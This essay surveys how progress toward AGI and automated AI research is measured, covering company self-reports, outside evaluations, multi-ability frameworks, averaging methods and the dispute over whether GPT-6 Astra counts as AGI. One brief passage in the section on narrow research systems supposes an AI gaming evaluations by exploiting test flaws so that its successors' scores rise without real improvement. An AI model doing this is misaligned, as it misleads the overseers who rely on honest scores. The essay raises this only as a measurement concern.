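A professor suggested the first milestone, writing 10,000 correct lines of code, because a model that could do this could rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard library for building AI systems. This has already happened, but probably not in the way the professor intended. Claude helped to write the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, which Lean's checker can test, but no equivalent can test PyTorch for every way that people might use it.

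It is unclear whether any model has passed the second milestone, because METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol fall on both sides of 40 hours. A forecasting researcher described a general difficulty with "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. He said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the risk it is meant to capture.

Fifteen of the 25 separated carrying out research from choosing what to research, and they often expected the choice to be harder to automate. Two thought that producing ideas was easy and that telling good ideas from bad ones was hard. The milestone about judging ideas addresses this difficulty directly and would be more informative than the one about lines of code.

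### What companies and outsiders have found

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built its "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. By this definition, the intern is on the execution side of the researchers' distinction.

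OpenAI judged that it had reached the goal, based on its own measurements. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had stated that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR likewise did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research. METR had special access to the model, but OpenAI had to approve METR's post, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

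Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. The figure rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise comes from changes in the work and how much from the raters. Even if Claude did that 26 per cent instantly, the formula above gives a speed-up of only 1.35 times. This calculation leaves out Claude's help with work it doesn't lead.

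People are also unreliable judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for tasks that experienced programmers did on their own software projects. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with the tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI tools are much better in 2026, but the trial is a good reason to prefer timed comparisons to impressions.

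Independent reviewers have judged some finished research by AI systems. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, which proposes an idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper, at a cost of about $15. Another language model reviewed the first version's papers. In 2025 the company submitted three papers by a second version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored high enough to be accepted, and the company withdrew it as planned.

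That was the first time a paper written entirely by such a system had passed this kind of review, but the standard was modest. Sakana AI said that workshops usually accept 60 to 70 per cent of papers, so one acceptance out of three was below average. Its staff also chose which three papers to submit, and they judged that none would have met the standard of the main conference.

Peter Kirgis and colleagues ran a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, another leading conference, before the papers were public. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result.

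| Evidence | Who judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern, 2026 | OpenAI | It met the company's own goal |
| Research led by Claude, 2026 | Anthropic's models | 26 per cent of the work |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR, with access from OpenAI | It would not fully automate AI research |
| The AI Scientist's second version, 2025 | Workshop reviewers | One paper of three was good enough |
| Kirgis and colleagues' agents, 2026 | Authors of the original research | Neither result was good enough |

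The companies' figures look better than the outsiders' partly because they measure easier work. An agent can lead a quarter of the daily work, such as fixing a training program or running a planned comparison, without being able to produce a paper that experts respect. But two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have favored their own approach. Blind reviewers would compare the agents' papers with the human ones more fairly.

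### Could a narrow system automate AI research?

AI research suits machines unusually well because most of the work is code and a small experiment can return a score within minutes. One professor told Field and colleagues that automation might consist of "a humongous search" through the settings that affect a model's performance. He saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work this way. Search programs that could do nothing else have already discovered learning rules that beat those designed by people. A company can also train a model specifically on AI research, as DeepMind trained AlphaProof on mathematics.

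The quick scores come mostly from small models, though, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. A full-scale training run takes months and costs a great deal, so a search can't try every idea at that scale, and somebody has to choose the few worth running.

The scores can also reward the wrong thing, as AlphaEvolve's sometimes did. If a system raised its successors' scores by exploiting flaws in the tests, the scores would suggest rapid progress even though the models had hardly improved.

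A narrow system that automated AI research would not be an AGI, since it could not plan a convention or clean a house. But it might bring AGI much closer, because the models it designed could be more general than itself. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and that automated AI research is four times as likely to appear soon if AGI is that close as if it is not. Seeing AI research automated should then raise their probability of AGI within ten years to 80 per cent.

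Whether the ratio is as high as four depends on what the automated research improves. A founder of an AI company told Field and colleagues that today's models are "spiky", meaning excellent in some subjects and weak in others. He expected self-improvement to get stuck in the subjects where a model lacks competence. If the system only finds ways to raise scores in coding and mathematics, its successors may be no better at running a kitchen. If it finds a way for models to learn from much less data, they could improve at nearly everything, including work for which nobody has written a test.

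Freelance work is one way to tell these outcomes apart. The Remote Labor Index is harder to optimise for than a coding test because it uses human judges, private projects and varied work. If machines do a growing share of AI research and scores on freelance work keep pace with scores in coding, the gains are spreading beyond coding. The rise from 2.5 to 41 per cent is an encouraging sign of this, but people were still directing the research behind those models, so it doesn't show what machines would achieve on their own.

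## Testing many abilities at once

A model with uneven abilities can reach a milestone that matches one of its strengths. The obvious remedy is to test the same model on many abilities and look for its weaknesses too. The test's designers must choose which abilities to include, which people to compare the model with, and how to combine the results into one verdict. Depending on these choices, the same model can look nearly human or far from it.

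### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The Levels of AGI form a grid in which the rows measure performance and the two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 "Emerging" on this grid. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the rows above "Competent" are "Expert" (at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults), "Virtuoso" (the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example of a "Virtuoso" narrow system.

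The scale is demanding because it compares systems with skilled adults. Most adults cannot translate Finnish, so a system could do it better than 95 per cent of all adults and still do it worse than the median translator.

A general system's row depends on how well it does most tasks, but *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence* notes that Morris and colleagues did not specify the tasks. According to VentureBeat's *Here is how far we are to achieving AGI according to DeepMind*, the same chatbots were "competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at other tasks, such as mathematics. Suppose a chatbot matches the median skilled adult at essays and coding and at nothing else. It is a "Competent" AGI if 55 of the 100 tasks on a list involve essays or coding, but an "Emerging" one if only 45 do.

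*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. Google DeepMind still controls both, and it also builds systems that people would rate on the scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise the grid for treating generality as something a system either has or lacks. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

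### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, replaced the unspecified tasks with a list of abilities. They define an AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Their list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying which test scores correlate. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

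Each of ten broad abilities counts for 10 per cent of the total, and a system with 100 per cent is an AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
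| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier that day | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
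| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Many of these tasks are easy for people. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for remembering anything from one conversation to the next. No later official total score appears to exist. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues.

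The list describes tasks without fixing the questions, so anyone can score a system by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train their models on the questions, but two people may give the same system different total scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to make up for the lack of another. A model that stores no lasting memories can reread a huge amount of text at the start of each task, and one that misremembers facts can search the internet. Such workarounds can work, as a diary does for a forgetful person, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rereading becomes too expensive and unreliable when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience. A task that long would therefore show whether rereading is good enough.

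### How the average decides the verdict

When a test adds up marks, strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose a system scores 90 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth. There are three common ways to average its scores:

arithmetic mean = (9 × 90 + 10) / 10 = 82

geometric mean = (90⁹ × 10)^(1/10) ≈ 72

harmonic mean = 10 / (9/90 + 1/10) = 50

A second system that scores 75 on everything gets 75 by all three methods. The uneven system scores higher than this on the arithmetic mean and lower on the other two, so which system ranks closer to AGI depends on the choice of average.

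The right choice depends on how far one ability can make up for the lack of another. A quiz team can do well even if one member knows nothing about sport, but quick reactions don't make a blind driver safe. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total score of 90 per cent and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

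Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, covers the whole range of averages with one formula:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how much a low score pulls down the result. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. He applied it to Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, starting from a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57.

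| Way of averaging | Invented system | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 72 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence measure | about 70 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI by one row and has made no progress by another, mostly because of its single zero, for storing memories. Measures that penalize weaknesses can also make steady progress look sudden. Fourati considered a future model that scored 30 on memory storage and the same as GPT-5 on everything else. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

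A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other scores are. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 only because Fourati replaces zeros with about a millionth of full marks. If he had used one per cent, its geometric mean would have been about 39 and its coherence score about 36. A third of the final score can therefore depend on which number replaces a zero.

The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 60 per cent for auditory processing because it was excellent at recognising speech, although it scored zero for rhythm and musical judgement. Fourati shows that a geometric mean of those sub-skills would be close to zero. A tone-deaf person who recognises speech perfectly would also score close to zero.

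Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24 is close to the 10 to 18 per cent it scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit. GPT-5's score on an easier test would have been close to the arithmetic mean instead. His measure is more useful as a warning that no single total describes a system well when the averages differ as much as they do for GPT-5.

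### Ten faculties and a human sample

Burnell and colleagues do not combine scores for their ten faculties into a total. Eight are basic, such as attention, learning and reasoning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic ones.

In their procedure, testers first give the system a wide variety of private tasks, which an independent party checks. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers work out what share of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores don't include this comparison, so GPT-5's 57 per cent doesn't mean it did better than 57 per cent of people.

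A system that scores above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many real situations, and one that scores at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would. Most people in the sample would therefore have what Burnell and colleagues call a significant weakness, a score below the median on at least one faculty. Scoring above the median on all ten would be strong evidence of a system's generality, but a system that narrowly failed might still be as well-rounded as a typical person. A fairer test would be whether the system's worst faculty is worse than most people's worst faculty.

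Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with three hypothetical systems. They say that learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition still lack good tests. Until those tests exist, nobody can complete a profile of a real model. The missing parts include learning, which is especially difficult for current models.

### Metaculus's four tests

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about when the first "weakly general" AI system will be announced. To qualify, a single system must

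- pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

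Different narrow methods might work on each of these tests, but imitating a shy teenager, which might work on one, doesn't help a system explore a dungeon in another. Requiring a system to pass all four makes an accidental pass less likely, but also makes a capable system more likely to fail. A system with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test has only about a 66 per cent chance of passing all four.

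The SAT rule can also exclude a system for reasons unrelated to its ability. A language model trained on much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could be excellent at school mathematics and still not qualify. Its failure would then be weak evidence about how general it is.

Metaculus also requires the system to be unified. It should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or report on its progress during the game. This rule is meant to exclude four separate programs in one package.

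### Ten programs and a dispatcher

A developer could build ten specialised programs, one for each ability on a published list, and add a dispatcher that sends each question to the right one. This is the "big switch statement" that worried Adams and colleagues. If every program scores 90, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are all 90, and so is the coherence measure. These measures can reveal uneven abilities, but this system's scores are even, so they don't show that it is a collection of separate programs.

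The dispatcher is arguably not general, because it cannot do anything its developer didn't foresee. The Levels of AGI support this view. Their "general" column, as reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), includes "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". New questions of a familiar kind would not reveal this limit, so the testers need new kinds of task. If they draw tasks at random from 100 kinds and the dispatcher can handle ten of those kinds, it has a one in 1,000 chance of passing three tasks in a row. If it could handle 80 kinds, its chance would be about one in two, and the testers would need ten tasks to bring that down to 11 per cent.

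Another reason is that its abilities don't help one another. Improving the mathematics program doesn't improve the one that reads maps. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many tasks need several abilities together. Following a film, for instance, requires seeing, hearing and remembering. A dispatcher that sends each question to only one program would fail at this. The developer could let the programs share information, but if they shared enough useful information, the ten programs would start to work as one system. There is also a limit to how much transfer a test should require, because people transfer skills only to some extent, and years of playing chess, for example, do little to improve someone's cooking.

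Burnell and colleagues give a reason to count the dispatcher as general. They would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules, and they note that the human brain also has modules with different functions. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work inside, so testers may not be able to separate the parts anyway. GPT-5 itself contained a dispatcher. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it in "Auto" mode, in which software chooses between a quick model and a slower reasoning model.

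Burnell and colleagues accept that this approach has a drawback. A model seems more intelligent when it has better software around it, much as a person would with a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers.

To find out what a product can do today, it makes sense to test the whole system. To count as general, the system must also handle unforeseen tasks, because a claim of generality is a prediction about tasks that nobody has tried yet. Testing this doesn't require looking inside the system. A dispatcher that sends each task to one of ten narrow programs would deserve to be called general if it kept handling new kinds of tasks. If it failed at the eleventh kind, it would be only a useful collection of narrow programs.

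### Do abilities rise together?

If a system's abilities are connected, testing a few of them can reveal a lot about the rest. Human abilities are connected in this way. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, g, or general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations, not to the number of things someone can do.

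The usual measure of such a pattern is the first principal component, the one number per test-taker that best accounts for the differences in scores. Krakauer calculated this for language models on five tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science.

| Test-takers | Number | Tests | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models with complete scores | 19 | 5 | 90% |
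| The same models, adjusted for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Models from March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| Models from April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| Models in an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| People, typical range | Many studies | Varies | 40–60% |

These shares are not directly comparable, because they depend on the number of tests. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, then

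share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Even if five tests were completely unrelated, one number per model would still explain 20 per cent of the variation in their scores. A share of 77 per cent on five tests corresponds to an average correlation of 0.71 between tests, and 66 per cent on twelve tests corresponds to 0.63, so the two results are closer than they look. Both agree with the finding behind the Epoch Capabilities Index that one number per model explains most of the variation in benchmark scores.

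Krakauer adjusted for release date because later models are better at nearly everything. The correlations between tests remained, so a model that is unusually good for its date on one test tends to be good on the others too. He also argues that the common factor weakened in 2024 as companies began to specialise their models. Seven models in each period are too few to be confident of that, and he calls his results provisional.

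He then subtracted the common factor from the scores and found that the remainders had an average correlation of −0.24. He concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But the subtraction itself produces most of this negative correlation. The five tests count almost equally in the common factor, so each model's five remainders add up to about zero, and a model with a positive remainder on one test must have negative ones elsewhere. With five tests, this gives an average correlation of −0.25 even without real trade-offs. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still positively correlated after the subtraction, as were school arithmetic and coding.

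A common factor among AI models may have different causes from the one in people. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Models likewise improve at everything as developers use more computing power and data. They also learn from much the same text, and companies work to raise their scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Even in people, psychologists disagree about whether the common factor, g, is a real cause or only a convenient summary of many overlapping processes. Ilić and Gignac concluded that language models' scores are better described as achievement than as intelligence.

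The correlations also can't show that every model lacks a particular ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories. If every model scores zero, there are no differences to correlate, and the common factor will look just as strong. None of Krakauer's five tests involves that kind of memory anyway.

A strong factor across many systems also doesn't show that any one of them is general. A hundred dispatchers, each with programs of randomly varying quality, would show no common factor, although some of them might be good at all ten abilities. The factor mainly justifies a limited prediction. If a developer trains a new language model in the usual way and it does well at coding, it will probably do well on science questions too. That prediction doesn't extend to systems built differently or to skills such as cooking.

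### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the release of GPT-6 Astra began "the AGI era". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that people may look back on this as the time AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model". He added that he personally thought "we're there". Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September.

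The AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with tests people had proposed over the years. It pointed out that neither man had given a definition or a test. Huang had earlier defined AGI as an agent that creates a billion-dollar app, but he did not mention this in his post.

The comparison lists strong results on several tests, including FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use on which OpenAI reported 72.6 per cent. But Astra scored only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional work, OpenAI reported 59.3 per cent, whereas Snorkel AI's leaderboard for version 1.1 lists 42.6 per cent. Different versions or settings could explain the gap.

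For the Turing test, the AGI Society had to cite evidence from earlier GPT models. It also cautions against crediting Astra with OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof, because a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra helped to formalise and check it. What counts as one system matters here because a company's models may together have a wider range of achievements than any product a customer can buy.

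| Design | What it requires | Position of Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | For "Competent", at least the skilled median on most non-physical tasks | Depends on the list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks on ten abilities | No published total; at most 90% if it stores no lasting memories |
| Burnell and colleagues | For no significant weakness, the human median on ten faculties | No published profile |
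| Metaculus | Four tests passed by one unified system | No published attempt; the SAT rule probably excludes it |

None of the four designs supports a confident yes, mostly because nobody has published the necessary tests. "Competent" is the easiest to argue for, since Astra is far better than the median skilled adult at mathematics and at many kinds of writing and coding. The case is much weaker if the list of tasks gives equal weight to long client projects or to learning a job over several weeks.

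Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, quotes his complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester criticises both men. It compares Huang's post to marketing and objects that Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but then switched to ten tasks from a bet, some of which look more like superintelligence than AGI.

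Marcus had agreed on those ten tasks with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage before Astra existed, so he did not invent them to exclude it. The two men count eight successes out of ten as strong evidence of generality, which is sensible because it tolerates an occasional slip. A system with an independent 90 per cent chance on each task would complete at least eight 93 per cent of the time, but all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Forrester's objection still applies to the choice of tasks. If most people would fail a task, failing it doesn't show that a system falls short of human-level intelligence.

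Live Science reports a different criticism, that Astra's record scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization" rather than general intelligence. This criticism doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3 very well, because the better harness helped Astra retain its reasoning but gave it no strategy for the games. It is therefore reasonable to check whether memory is a weakness.

OpenAI could run a simple, inexpensive test of Astra's memory by giving it an address in the morning and asking for it in the evening, or by teaching it an unfamiliar card game on Monday and checking whether it plays better on Friday. Under Burnell and colleagues' rules, Astra could use any of the product's built-in notes or memory features, as long as the people it competed against could keep notes too.
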